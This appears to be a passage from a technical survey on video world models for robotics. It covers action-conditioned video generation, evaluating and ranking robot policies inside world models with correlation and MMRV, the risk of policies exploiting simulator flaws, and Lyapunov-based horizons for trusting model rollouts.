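Before the extra training, Wan2.1 generated attractive video but took its instructions as text, which made precise movements hard to specify. After training on actions, the much smaller SVD beat that version of Wan2.1 on all four tasks. Training on actions was not essential for a good result, though, since Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that received only text, reached 64.8% on recognition.

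Across models, ratings from image-quality and aesthetic predictors were a poor guide to success on the recognition task. Similarity between the predicted and true frames, measured by LPIPS, was a better guide. Zhang and colleagues call this similarity "controllability" because a model has to follow the action to predict the right view. Their result is evidence against judging a model by how good its frames look, but not against measuring how closely they match the true frames. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that a better FVD means a better simulator, although Zhang and colleagues did not use FVD in this comparison.

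The gain on the robot arm was small, equivalent to four more successes in 200 attempts. Contact is harder to predict than a change of view. But when the agent started from a weaker policy, SVD raised its success rate from 24.0% to 44.7%, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the agent performs without the model.

Generating more rollouts also helped. When the average number per recognition episode rose from 3 to 11, success with the trained SVD rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Model exploitation was apparently not a serious problem here, perhaps because the agent compared only a few plans, all proposed by a reasonably competent policy.

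### Ranking robot policies inside a world model

Testing robot policies on real hardware is slow, so several groups test them in video models instead. Usually, the policy receives a generated frame and chooses an action, and the video model generates what happens next. A person or a vision-language model then judges whether the robot succeeded.

Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the policies, plotted by these two rates, lie exactly on a rising line. Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, they find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it, counting 0 if there is none. They then average these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 70%, 60% and 20% of the time, and the simulation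 swaps the top two. The MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared predictions from a fine-tuned version of Google's Veo video model with more than 1,600 real trials. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on familiar tasks. The team also used the model to predict whether a new background, distracting objects or a different object to move would harm the best policy most. These predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real results and an MMRV of 0.06.

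However, the simulated success rates were too low, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something else. The rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score them.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.983, and an MMRV of 0.002, for six policies in 90 sessions each. This was an easier test because the model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so a flawed generated frame could not change the policy's actions.

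Agreement varies widely between world models. *BWM* (2026) lists correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 for six of them, based on five policies and measured against a conventional physics simulator instead of real trials. With only five policies, a correlation below about 0.88 could easily be due to chance, and the difference between 0.978 and 0.986 means very little.

Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, whereas Veo made them too hard. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a worse failure, in which some models ranked the Octo policy above the OpenVLA policy, even though OpenVLA performs better in reality.

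### Why ranking is more forgiving than training

A world model can rank policies correctly even if every success rate it predicts is wrong. Suppose two policies succeed 70% and 50% of the time, but the model makes the task too hard and predicts 50% and 35%. The order is still correct, and it would reverse only if the model's errors favoured the worse policy by more than 20 points.

Ranking also involves much less searching than planning does. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, five plans chosen without using the model have a 0.5% chance of including the overrated one, while a planner that searches all 1,000 always finds it. Policies developed outside the model are like those five plans, because the model's mistakes played no part in selecting them.

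*WorldGym* (2025) added random noise to OpenVLA's actions and tested the resulting policies in a world model. The model greatly overestimated their success, apparently because it tended to generate successful outcomes for unusual actions. It still ranked the least noisy policy highest, so the flaw did not prevent it from identifying the best policy. But a policy trained inside that model could learn to produce unusual actions because the model wrongly predicts that they will succeed.

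Ranking loses this protection if researchers use the model to choose among hundreds of policies, because picking the highest simulated score is itself a search. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that a simulator that matches real results on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

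Training inside a video model can still work. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that this training raised a robot policy's real-world success rate by 23.4% on one task and 13.3% on another. Another round of refining the model and the policy together added 13.3% on average. Researchers can therefore reduce the risk of exploitation, particularly by updating the model as the policy changes.

### Can a model come with an expiry date?

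MACURA and NEUBAY judge during a rollout whether to continue. It would also be useful to know beforehand how many steps to trust. If a small error ε grows by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step, it reaches a tolerance d after

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{d}{\epsilon}$$

steps. The growth rate λ is called a *Lyapunov exponent*. With λ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after 46 steps.

Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, combines this formula with guarantees based on symmetry. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table. A model is *equivariant* to rotation if turning the whole scene turns its prediction in the same way. Wang proves that an exactly equivariant model makes errors of the same size in the original scene and in every rotated copy, at any horizon. The errors may still be large, but we can learn their size in every orientation by testing one.

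The proof assumes that the encoder and the dynamics model both respect the symmetry exactly, that the corresponding changes to the latent state preserve distances, and that the real environment has the same symmetry. A wall along one side of the table would break the last assumption. Most networks aren't designed to meet the first, and a camera that views the table at an angle makes it harder to meet.

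To set the horizon, Wang uses the learned model's derivatives to estimate how fast errors grow. The strictest version of the method's guarantee is tight only if the dynamics stretch and shrink differences uniformly, and it gives no horizon otherwise. For ordinary models without built-in symmetry, the method gives only a provisional horizon, which needs checking against held-out data.

In one test, an agent had to forecast a chaotic system of 40 variables with a limited number of new observations. Wang kept the forecasting model fixed and changed only the estimate of error growth that determined when the agent made an observation. The forecast error exceeded the limit in a median of 10% of steps with an equivariant model's estimate, compared with 63% with an ordinary model's. The ordinary model did worse because it overestimated error growth about threefold, which led the agent to use up its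 observations too early. Extra calibration data eliminated the difference.

The method also predicted error growth well for some published TD-MPC2 models, but larger models did not consistently give better-calibrated horizons. It failed on Push-T, where the local growth rate explained only 2% of the variation in a test of the rollout horizon. Errors there did not grow or shrink at a steady exponential rate, so the formula had no useful λ.
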